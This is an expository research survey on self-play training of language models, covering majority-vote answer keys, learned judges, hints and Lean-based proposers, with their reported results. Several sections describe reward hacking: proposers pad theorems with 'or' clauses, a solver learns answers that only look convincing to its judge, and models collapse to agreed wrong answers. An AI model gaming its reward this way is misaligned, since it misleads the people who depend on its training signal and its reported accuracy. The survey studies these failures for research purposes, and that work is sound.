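Most questions in ordinary language can't be settled by a program, so a system whose proposer writes such questions needs another source of answers. The source that needs the fewest extra resources is the solver itself, which answers each question several times. The system then treats the most frequent answer as correct.

### The solver's vote as the answer key

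R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer is prompted to write a mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, along with its answer. R-Zero takes the answer key from a vote among the solver's answers instead of using the proposer's answer.

In each iteration of R-Zero, the proposer first trains for five steps, with a reward that peaks when half of the solver's ten attempts agree. It then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven attempts agree. The solver trains on these for 15 steps and earns a reward for giving the majority-vote answer, which may have come from only three of the ten attempts.

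*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version in which one model plays both roles. The proposer gets only a topic, such as word problems that lead to linear equations. The solver makes four attempts, and the proposer earns a reward unless all four agree or all four differ. Chen and colleagues considered using the proposer's own answer as the key, but saw no reason to trust it more than the solver's. For programming tasks, they do rely on the proposer, which writes five tests per task. The proposer also writes the expected outputs, unlike in Absolute Zero, so a test can be wrong.

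Both methods improved the models. These are R-Zero's average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, with a comparison in which the proposer never trained:

| Starting model | Before | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

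Training the proposer accounts for most of the gain in three of the four models, but for the larger Qwen model, an untrained proposer produced about two thirds of the gain. The smaller Qwen model's score on general reasoning tests also rose from 26.3 to 31.2, although it practiced only on math questions.

Chen and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A coding version of the model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on competitive programming problems. Part of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly. A model rewarded only for correct formatting gained 11 of the 16 points on linear equations, but only 3.5 of the 16 on multiplication. The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best test score a run reached in 100 steps.

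One of the printed questions shows where a vote can go wrong. It asks for

$$384\div(52\times 2)+7^3-111,$$

which is about 235.69. The solver worked out that 384 divided by 104 is about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235. If most attempts dropped the fraction in the same way, 235 would become the answer key. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

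### How often the vote is right

To estimate the accuracy of R-Zero's answer keys, Huang and colleagues compared its majority-vote answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treated as correct, on 200 questions from each of three iterations. The answers matched 79% of the time in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate measurement using Google's Gemini as the reference gave 71%, 56% and 49%, then 42% in a fourth iteration. The two sets of estimates differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply by both measures.

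The fall comes at least partly from the method working as intended. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep the solver's answers divided, and the vote is less reliable on harder questions. The solver saved after the first iteration answered 59% of that iteration's questions correctly, but only 47% of the questions from the third.

The model's own scores eventually fell too. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first iteration, peaked at 49.1 after the third, and fell to 46.5 in the fourth. (The table above gives 49.9 for the peak because the paper reports two slightly different figures.) A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first iteration.

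Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answer keys alone explain the decline in scores. The smallest model's scores began to fall when 71% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. The researchers suspect that training only on self-generated material also makes a model's output less varied and amplifies its biases. In another test, where one model played both roles, its keys were less accurate from the start (63%, falling to 33% by the third iteration), and its scores declined after the first iteration.

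### Agreement without correctness

Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20%, to 60 dollars, and the question asks for the original price. The answer is 75 dollars, but a common mistake is to add 20% to 60, which gives 72. Say the solver answers 72 in half of its attempts and 75 in 30%. The vote makes 72 the answer key. If each round of training triples the odds of the answer it rewards, the solver's answers change like this:

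| | 72 (wrong) | 75 (right) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one round | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| After two rounds | 90% | 6% | 4% |

As the solver gets worse, its answers agree with each other more often. R-Zero writes new questions in each iteration and would reject a discount question once nine of ten attempts gave the same answer. But the mistake of adding the percentage back to reverse a discount affects every question about discounts, so it can grow stronger even if no question is repeated.

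An ambiguous question can give the proposer a higher reward than a clear one. If nine of ten attempts at $17\times 6$ agree on 102, R-Zero's formula gives the proposer 0.2. "How many days are there from Monday to Friday?" has two defensible answers, four and five, depending on whether both ends count. If the attempts split evenly, the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1 for a question with nothing to learn. Huang and colleagues expect their filter to remove many ambiguous questions because the answers to them scatter. This works for questions with many readings, but one with two readings passes easily.

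The solver can also benefit from ambiguity. Its attempts can agree on the number of days from Monday to Friday just because it has a habit, such as always counting both ends, whereas agreeing on the result of a long calculation usually requires doing the calculation correctly in most attempts.

Some models trained in this kind of loop have lost nearly all their accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on majority-vote answers until it answered 1 to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case on competition problems. The votes were almost always wrong from the start, agreement approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

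R-Zero improved even though a third or more of its answer keys were wrong, so wrong votes are probably not always this harmful. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A training step adds up the updates from many questions, and in the paper's measurements, a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the vote is wrong in a different way on each question, the errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the updates from correct votes share a direction. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

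The errors cancel only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same fraction by one rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer kept that direction. Training on true answers still gave better final results. Their questions came from a fixed dataset, whereas a proposer in self-play may find one kind of confusing question and write it repeatedly. The solver's errors would then be related, as with the discounts, and would add up.

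The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several safeguards, such as ignoring votes with weak agreement or comparing answers to related questions, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Removing the filter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the reward or the admission filter keeps self-play stable. One model with 4 billion parameters both proposed and solved deduction tasks like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. With these tasks, they could hide the true outputs from the proposer, the solver or both and still measure accuracy.

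The solver's reward depends either on the program's true output or on agreement among the solver's 16 attempts. With agreement, an answer shared by 12 attempts earns 12/16, whether or not it is right. The proposer earns one minus the solver's pass rate, which the system measures against either the true output or the output the proposer gives for its program. When the filter is on, a program must finish and give the same output in two runs, much as in Absolute Zero's validation. When it is off, the system accepts anything it can read as a task.

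Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations, such as `ADD`, `MAX` and `IF`-style choices, on two whole-number variables. The model had not seen this language in pretraining. An expression like `MAX(x, NEG(y))`, the larger of $x$ and $-y$, always has exactly one value because the language has no randomness or decimals.

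| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true output | true output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| true output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| its own claim | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| true output | true output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| its own claim | true output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| true output | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
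| its own claim | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, with the filter, a solver that never saw a true output did almost as well as one that did. Without the filter, every version ended near zero, and the models also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code.

The failures had different causes. Within about 200 steps, solvers rewarded for agreement had learned to agree almost completely on answers that were almost all wrong. Solvers rewarded for the true output were hurt by programs that have no single true output. For example, a program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time, so a correct prediction can fail to match the recorded output. Pu and colleagues say that such programs filled the training data and made the reward uninformative. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but less clearly why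 its accuracy fell so far below its starting level.

Results from the small language, where every task has one definite answer, support this distinction. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got much worse without the filter, so ambiguous outputs can't be the whole reason for their collapse. Solvers rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy. Each score comes from 150 expressions and has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the small gains with the filter are less certain than the large losses without it. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results suggest a slightly narrower claim, that a true answer key can prevent collapse when every task has one definite answer, but an agreement reward needs a filter even then.

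### When only the proposer sees the truth

Without the filter, the Python solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. This seems surprising, since one might expect true outputs to help.

Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer with access to true outputs writes more clearly defined programs. A solver can reach agreement on these more quickly, and because its own reward doesn't favour the right answer, it reaches a wrong consensus sooner. The same combination of rewards was stable with the filter on.

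The explanation is plausible, but the effect may not be general. In Python, the effect was on the speed of the collapse, since both versions ended near zero. In the small language, the version whose proposer used true outputs finished at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the version without them.

### A leaky filter

Next, Pu and colleagues made the filter unreliable by having it admit, with a fixed probability, each program that failed its check. Neither role's reward used true outputs in these runs. With a probability of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

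The average over a broader mix of tests did not show this collapse at first, because it included easier and less closely related problems. At 40%, it was 0.329, slightly better than the 0.313 before training, and it fell below that only at 70%. The gap on the training tasks gives a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires true answers, which a system that depends on voting doesn't have.

Even with the strict filter, the model eventually stopped learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. In the run where both rewards used true outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by reusing old tasks, and stopped improving after about step 440.

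Loosening the filter to leak rates of up to 20% left the share of admitted tasks flat, so Pu and colleagues think the main limit was finding tasks of suitable difficulty. They also tried a strict filter for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. This run kept up with the fully strict one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. They recommend finding new tasks in other ways, such as adding some from outside the loop.

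### The filter is also a checker

The training runs that used no true outputs in either reward still depended on a Python interpreter. The filter used it to check that each program ran and, as far as two executions could show, had only one output, but the solver never received that output. The model could still reach a wrong consensus, but it mostly avoided doing so when every task was well defined.

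An ordinary question such as "How many days are there from Monday to Friday?" has no such test. It can't be run twice to see whether it has one answer, and asking the solver twice only adds two more votes. The nearest equivalent in R-Zero is the rule that three to seven of ten attempts must agree, which uses the same kind of vote as the reward. Huang and colleagues measured a drop of 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning when they removed the rule, but R-Zero's models declined even with it in place.

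The experiments in *Survive or Collapse* show that voting can work when an outside check guarantees that tasks are well defined. Pu and colleagues state their conclusion about self-play in general, but their experiments don't show that question-and-answer self-play is stable where nothing can be executed.

### A judge that learns

Some systems bring in outside material, such as human-written examples in R-Few and documents in SPICE. Others use no outside material and replace the vote instead. In VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Chengsong Huang, R-Zero's first author, suggested adding a third model that judges answers and improves along with the proposer and solver.

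*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score each answer, and the score is the solver's reward. This lets the proposer ask for things that have no single correct answer, such as a story or advice. To train the judge without relying on its own opinions, Chu and colleagues give it pairs of answers and assume in advance which is better. In some pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In others, an answer that the models assembled from smaller subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

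With 4-billion-parameter models, J-Zero raised the average score on tests with checkable answers from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. On open-ended tasks, it raised the average from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7 for R-Zero. In the same comparison, J-Zero was still improving after ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked after two.

Much of this advantage came from starting with a good judge. J-Zero's judge starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to score answers, so "zero data" describes only the training after that. With the judge frozen, the system still made about four fifths of the gain on checkable tests and three fifths on open-ended ones. Training the judge mattered mainly in later iterations, because with a frozen judge the system stopped improving after about three.

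The assumed preferences were not always right. Chu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the answer assembled from subtasks only 21% of the time in the first iteration, so most of those pairs initially trained the judge on the wrong preference. That figure rose to 70 to 80% in later iterations.

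A learned judge also gives both the proposer and the solver something new to exploit. The proposer's reward is one minus the judge's average score, less a penalty for repetition. Most rewards based on the pass rate drop to zero for impossible tasks, but this one is highest for requests that nobody could answer well. J-Zero limits the damage by training the solver only on the tasks where the scores of its answers vary most.

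The solver can learn to write answers that merely look right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on grade-school word problems, using its own judgments of its answers as the reward. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and all three judges on a panel approved 55% of them.

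When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the result. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason. In a programming test, the same rule made a weaker judge slightly worse. A proposer in self-play looks for problems at the limit of the solver's ability. A judge of similar strength would often get these problems wrong too, so its answer would be little better than another vote.

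Zhou used human-written problems and a different kind of judge, so these numbers don't apply to J-Zero. J-Zero's gains on tests with exact answers also show that its solver learned more than how to get high scores from the judge. Its gains on open-ended benchmarks are harder to interpret, because language models also grade those benchmarks and may share the judge's weaknesses.

### A hint in place of a judge

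Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use neither a vote nor a judge. The proposer writes a request $q$ together with a hint $h$. The solver first writes an answer $a$, made up of $T$ fragments, without the hint. G-Zero then measures how much less probable this answer becomes once the solver has seen the hint:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\bigr].$$

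A large $\delta$ means the solver would have written something quite different with the hint. The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger $\delta$, and the solver is trained to prefer the answer it writes with the hint to the one it wrote without, so that ideally it learns to do without hints.

Over two rounds, G-Zero slightly raised the average score across tests of conversation, instruction-following and mathematics, from 34.0 to 35.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for a Llama model of the same size. R-Zero lowered both averages, although the Qwen model scored higher in mathematics with R-Zero than with G-Zero. G-Zero was designed for open-ended tasks like the conversation test, where it improved the Llama model's score but slightly lowered the Qwen model's.

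The proposer can exploit this reward in simple ways. A hint can change the solver's answer through length alone, so Huang and colleagues penalise hints over 200 characters. They also penalise repeated questions. A hint can also give away the solution, which produces a large $\delta$ but teaches the solver little about finding it. They therefore train the solver only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, even though the proposer's reward favours high values.

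A harder problem is that $\delta$ measures how much an answer changes, not whether it improves. For the question about the discounted price, the hint "add the 20% back" could move a solver from the correct 75 dollars to 72. The proposer would earn a reward for this hint, and if the pair passed the filter, the solver would train to prefer the wrong answer. G-Zero's theoretical guarantee assumes such cases are rare.

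## Problems that are hard but useless

When Lean checks every proof, the solver can't drift towards a wrong consensus, but the proposer can still drift towards problems that are true and hard for the solver but don't help it with anything else. The clearest evidence comes from Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), a system by Bailey and colleagues, who ran it for far more rounds than STP was run and repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed.

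### A third role

Besides a proposer and a solver, SGS has a Guide, which grades the proposer's problems. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. The proposer receives an unsolved target and is asked for a lemma or related theorem that is easier to prove and would help prove the target. The solver tries to prove the new statement eight times, and the Guide compares the statement with the target.

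The Guide gives three grades. Relevance runs from 0, for a copy of the target or a trivial and unrelated statement, to 5, for a lemma that would make the target much easier. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. Complexity describes the conclusion and runs from 0, for a single clear claim, to 4, for three or more largely unrelated claims joined by "or". Together they give

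$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\bigr),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero. The highest possible score is 8. The proposer's reward is the product

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\cdot R_{\text{guide}},$$

rescaled within each batch to lie between 0 and 1. $R_{\text{solve}}$ is one minus the pass rate, or zero if every attempt fails or the pass rate is in the top 30% of the batch.

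Suppose the solver proves a clean lemma of relevance 4 in one of eight attempts. The Guide gives the lemma 7 points, so the product before rescaling is $0.875\times 7\approx 6.1$. An equally hard statement that joins four unrelated inequalities with "or" gets zero.

The formula penalizes irrelevance less. A clean, nontrivial theorem unrelated to the target gets $1+2+1=4$ points. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the product is 3.5. A perfect lemma, with 8 points, gets only 3.0 if the solver proves it five times in eight.

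The Guide would give a clean copy of the target 3 points, but copying is still a poor strategy. The target is unsolved, so all eight attempts at the copy will usually fail.

### Where the targets came from

The 3,323 targets come from Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of problems that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues wanted statements that were hard but probably true. They first removed those that STP's trained model proved in more than half of eight attempts. Kimina-Prover-Preview, a stronger prover, then made eight attempts at each remaining statement and eight at its negation. The researchers removed statements whose negation Kimina proved, because these were false, and statements that Kimina proved more than twice.

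They drew 5,000 of the remaining statements at random and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to identify the unprovable ones. It rejected about a third. Some unprovable statements probably remain, since this last filter relies on a model's judgment, so the best achievable score is unknown and likely below 100%. This matters little for comparisons between methods that work on the same targets, because it affects all of them.

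### Taking the system apart

Bailey and colleagues measured each version by its cumulative solve rate, the share of targets it had proved at least once. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, with no proposer. The baseline solver and the SGS solver both train only on problems that they prove in at most half of their attempts.

| Version | What the proposer sees | What the proposer is trained on | Result |
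|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | an unsolved target | pass rate and Guide | estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | an unsolved target | pass rate | estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | an unsolved target | nothing | better than the baseline, worse than no Guide |
| No target | the same request every time | pass rate | no better than the baseline |

In the version without targets, the proposer was prompted to write an "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem from a random area of mathematics, although the reward depended only on the pass rate. It wrote many problems that were difficult for the solver, but the system solved no more targets than the baseline. Bailey and colleagues call the problems "completely useless" for solving targets.

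The targets cover a range of subjects, so any broadly useful skill the solver learned from these problems should have helped with at least some of them. Practice on these problems might still have improved the solver at something else.

The version without the Guide did better, but its proposer eventually collapsed. After about 4 million attempts, it began to produce many more problems that the solver could prove, but their conclusions became long and complicated. The share of its problems with "or" in the conclusion rose to nearly 100%, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to almost ten times the length of a target's. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

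Freezing the proposer, as AlphaProof does, prevents this drift, but the solver soon learned most of what it could from the frozen proposer's problems. Fewer and fewer of them were still hard enough to train on, and the system came to resemble the baseline. A proposer trained on the pass rate alone did better overall, even though it ended up writing bad problems.

Since a growing number of provable theorems can hide such a collapse, Chen and Li propose a different count. In their network, where neighbouring theorems are about equally hard, they count for a prover $f$

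$$\bigl|\{x' : \text{some } x \text{ has } \operatorname{succ}(x,f)\ge p \text{ and } \operatorname{dist}(x,x')\le\tau\}\bigr|,$$

where $\operatorname{succ}(x,f)$ is the prover's pass rate on $x$ and $\operatorname{dist}(x,x')$ is the number of steps between two theorems in the network. This is the number of theorems within $\tau$ steps of one the prover can prove. Six provable theorems crowded into one corner of the network count for less than six spread over two regions. By this measure, a thousand variations on one padded statement would add little.

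### How "or" makes an easy theorem hard

The inequality $x^2+y^2\ge 2xy$ holds for all real numbers because it is $(x-y)^2\ge 0$ rearranged. Suppose the solver proves it in 95% of its attempts. It is then a trivial problem, and a reward of one minus the pass rate averages only 0.05. The proposer can make it harder by putting three other inequalities in front:

```
example (x y : ℝ) :
    x^3 + y^3 ≥ 3*x*y ∨ x^4 + 1 ≤ x ∨
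    (x + y)^2 ≤ x^2 + y^2 ∨ x^2 + y^2 ≥ 2*x*y := by
  right; right; right
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The symbol `∨` means "or", so proving one of the four claims is enough. Each `right` skips the leftmost remaining claim, and the last line proves the original inequality. The other three claims all fail when $x=y=1$, so the proof must use the fourth.

A solver that picks a claim at random now succeeds in about 24% of its attempts. With eight attempts, this reward peaks at a success rate of 26%, so four claims give the proposer nearly the maximum reward without making the mathematics any harder.

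The solver trains on its correct proofs, which consist of a method it already knew and three uses of the `right` tactic. It might learn the useful habit of testing each claim with small numbers before choosing, or only that the true claim usually comes last. Either way, the proposer can make the problems hard again by adding more claims or moving the true one.

Wei and colleagues argue that a capable proposer will tend to pose problems that are hard but useless. With eight attempts, the average of their own reward has a single peak at a pass rate of around 0.2. For rewards of the form $s^a(1-s)^b$, where $s$ is the observed pass rate, the peak is near $a/(a+b)$. A different formula moves the peak, but the proposer still earns the most reward by keeping the solver's pass rate there, which it can do without teaching the solver anything useful.

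A proposer that can adjust difficulty can keep the solver's pass rate steady without ever writing a new kind of problem. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" proposer that adjusts a single feature, such as the length of the numbers in a multiplication. A proposer can also chain moderately hard problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. Suppose the solver gets each one right 80% of the time. A chain of seven then has a pass rate of about 21%. If the solver improves to 90%, the proposer can get back to that rate with 15 problems, and at 95% with 31. The solver has become more reliable, but only at one kind of problem.

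In programming, a proposer that controls the tests could write one that passes at random with the ideal probability. This isn't possible in Lean, where a proof is either correct or not. Wei and colleagues add that a proposer unaware of its own situation might never design such strategies, even if it were superintelligent. But the proposer without a Guide came to produce long "or" statements, and no one showed that it understood its situation. For reinforcement learning to lead to such statements, the proposer only has to generate a few by chance and be rewarded for them.

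Difficulty doesn't guarantee quality in other fields either. *CasePlay* (2026), a paper on self-play in medicine, graded the quality of questions that the solver answered correctly half the time. It describes a "difficulty-quality mismatch" in methods that reward the proposer for intermediate difficulty.

### How much the Guide helps

The figures of 67.1% and 65.5% are estimates of where each version would level off if it kept running. Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

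$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

to the cumulative solve rate $R_C$ after $C$ attempts. $R_0$ is the initial rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is where the curve has risen halfway to the ceiling, and $B$ controls how steeply it rises. They left out the first 100,000 attempts because the rapid early gains distort the fit.

The Guide raised the estimated ceiling by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 targets. When the researchers refitted the full system's curve to 100 random halves of the data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered it by 1.6%. This gain is therefore not much larger than the uncertainty in fitting a single curve, and refitting doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

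The full system was also ahead at every point in training, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cumulative rate never falls and an early lead can last a long time. But if the lead began well before 4 million attempts, the Guide must have done more than prevent the later collapse, perhaps by favouring relevant lemmas from the start.

The evidence that the Guide prevents the collapse is much stronger. Without the Guide, the share of "or" statements rose from under 10% to nearly 100%, which is far too large an increase to be noise, and this didn't happen with the Guide. But the researchers wrote the grading rules after inspecting bad problems, and the rules penalise conclusions with many "or" clauses. The experiment therefore shows that a Guide can suppress a known fault, which is easier than recognising a new one.

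Other kinds of padding might get past the grading. A very long calculation can be a single equation with no "or" and no unnecessary assumptions, so the complexity and redundancy grades might not penalize it. Only the relevance grade would, and an unrelated theorem can still earn half of the available points.

The Guide's parameters also stay fixed while the proposer trains against it. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, since the lemmas that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour problems that are soon followed by a solution to the target. This would replace part of the fixed rules with evidence about what helped, though a problem can come shortly before a solution without contributing to it.

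The same difficulty affects one of their observations. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the problems the proposer had written for that target. Bailey and colleagues note that one would expect this if the problems helped. But the same pattern would also appear if the solver were improving for some other reason, because related lemmas would become provable at about the same time as the target.

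### The main results

The full system's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of the baseline, which had solved 1,977 of the targets (59.5%). SGS passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. This comparison is fairly convincing because the researchers tried three training methods, each with four learning rates (which set the size of the updates), and compared SGS with the best. SGS used the same learning rate as that baseline.

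After 8 million attempts, SGS had also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved in 4 million attempts. The baseline's score on this set is zero by definition, and a second run of it would probably have solved a few of them by luck, so the steady rise in SGS's score is more informative than its lead over the baseline.

SGS solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model with almost a hundred times as many parameters. But the larger model had only four attempts at each target and no training on them, while SGS could make 1,600 attempts at a target over 200 rounds and learn from its successes. Bailey and colleagues use the larger model's score as a reference point. The comparison shows that extra training on a particular set of problems can make up for a much smaller model size, but it doesn't show that the smaller model became the better prover in general.

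Some of SGS's advantage over STP, which it overtook after about a million attempts, may also come from its solver rather than the quality of its proposed problems. Bailey and colleagues ran STP's published code with a larger batch size and the learning rate that had worked best for expert iteration, the method STP uses to train its solver. In their tests without a proposer, expert iteration did worse than SGS's method.

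### When the solver stops varying

A proposer can also fail because of how its solver trains. The rewards in SGS depend on problems that the solver sometimes proves and sometimes doesn't, so its attempts have to vary. Researchers measure this variation by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v),$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of writing fragment $v$ next. They average it over the fragments of the text. It is zero if the model always writes the same thing.

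If a solver has a 50% pass rate on every problem, eight attempts per problem will give mixed results on more than 99% of them. If it instead has a 99% pass rate on half of the problems and 1% on the rest, its average is still 50%, but only about 8% of the problems will give mixed results, so the proposer gets almost no reward to learn from.

Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, a method that scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. The solver's entropy fell rapidly and its pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. Either pass rate gives the proposer no reward, so it didn't learn. The system had essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without a proposer, even though the proposer's reward still included the Guide.

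CISPO's scoring of attempts probably contributes to this. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each correct proof gets a weight of about +0.4 and the failed attempt gets about −2.6, so training pushes the solver strongly away from the one failed attempt. The solver's usual method in SGS never penalises failed attempts, and it would skip this problem because the pass rate is above one half.

With the usual method, entropy declined slowly when the solver trained on the targets alone but remained stable in SGS. Bailey and colleagues think the proposer's new problems help keep the solver's attempts varied, and that this variation gives the proposer a reward it can learn from. They don't rule out CISPO, but think it would need an extra training term to preserve entropy or keep the solver close to the original model.

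Entropy can fall even when the proposer is trained. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy fell during self-play in Absolute Zero, and that it fell more slowly without proposer training. It suggests that training one model in both roles doubles the pressure on that model. SGS uses separate models, which may be why its entropy stayed stable.

### Is it only the reward?

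Bad problems like the long "or" statements are partly a fault of the reward, and a better formula can help, since adding the Guide to the reward kept the problems clean. But the other experiments show that the reward is not the only cause.

The version without the Guide and the version without targets used the same reward, but only the first showed its proposer the targets. Because of this, the version without the Guide did considerably better than ordinary reinforcement learning, while the version without targets did no better. Putting an unsolved target in the prompt affected the solve rate more than adding the Guide did. With CISPO, even the full reward did not help.

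*CompassPlay* ran another test on the same 3,323 targets, though its proposer saw solved theorems. After 150 rounds, the system had solved 2,010 targets with a reward based only on difficulty. It had solved 2,031 when the proposer was instead rewarded for moving the solver in the same direction as the theorem in the prompt, multiplied by a factor that penalised copying. With this second reward, the system reached 2,010 using 40% less computation, but the final difference was only 21 targets, and each version was run once.

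In the version without the penalty for copying, 71% of the problems eligible for reward at round 115 were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. Yet over rounds 15 to 115, this version was on average about three targets ahead of the one rewarded for difficulty. Using only the penalty for copying put the system about eight targets behind. The solver was also training on the targets, so the total can keep rising even when most of the proposed problems are poor.

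In programming, *CompassPlay* compared Absolute Zero's difficulty-based reward with leaving the proposer role untrained. The reward raised the average coding score from 55.0 to 56.9, but the mathematics score was slightly lower, at 47.7 compared with 48.0. *CompassPlay*'s own reward did better, with 58.4 in coding and 50.4 in mathematics. This reward measures whether a task would push the solver towards the correct solutions of 32 human-written competition problems, which the pass rate doesn't show.

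## Loss of variety

Each of the long "or" statements was a bad problem on its own. A proposer can also write problems that are individually sound and suitably hard but so similar that the solver soon has little left to learn from them. The problems can repeat the same wording, require the same skill in different words, or come from fewer and fewer topics.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of repeated wording. Three questions from different iterations of self-play ask how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. The questions differ only in their opening words.

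Another group of questions in *R-Diverse* tests the same skill repeatedly. One asks for the smallest positive $n$ such that $n$ is divisible by 3, $n+1$ by 4 and $n+2$ by 5. The next uses 5, 7 and 11 as the divisors. The same method solves both, although the first is easy to solve without it because $n = 3$ gives 3, 4 and 5.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, found that a proposer's questions covered fewer topics after training. Mishra sorted about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 groups by meaning and counted how many of these groups the proposer's questions fell into. The untrained model's questions covered 89 groups, and after training with R-Zero they covered 65. A single group held 951 questions, roughly two fifths of the total, and almost all of them asked when one polynomial divides another. Of the five that Mishra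 prints, three are solved by making the two polynomials equal. For example, the smallest $n$ for which $x^n+\dots+x+1$ is divisible by $x^2+x+1$ is $n=2$. Another has no answer, because $x^2+x+1$ never divides $x^n+1$.

### Why the most common problem wins

If the reward $r(q)$ depends only on the problem $q$, the proposer's average reward is $\sum_q \pi(q)\,r(q)$, where $\pi(q)$ is the probability that it writes $q$. Repeating one high-reward problem therefore earns the same average as writing a thousand different problems with that reward.

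Training then tends to favour whichever of the good problems is already most common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in an idealised model, the probabilities of two outcomes $i$ and $j$ change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i a_i-\pi_j a_j,$$

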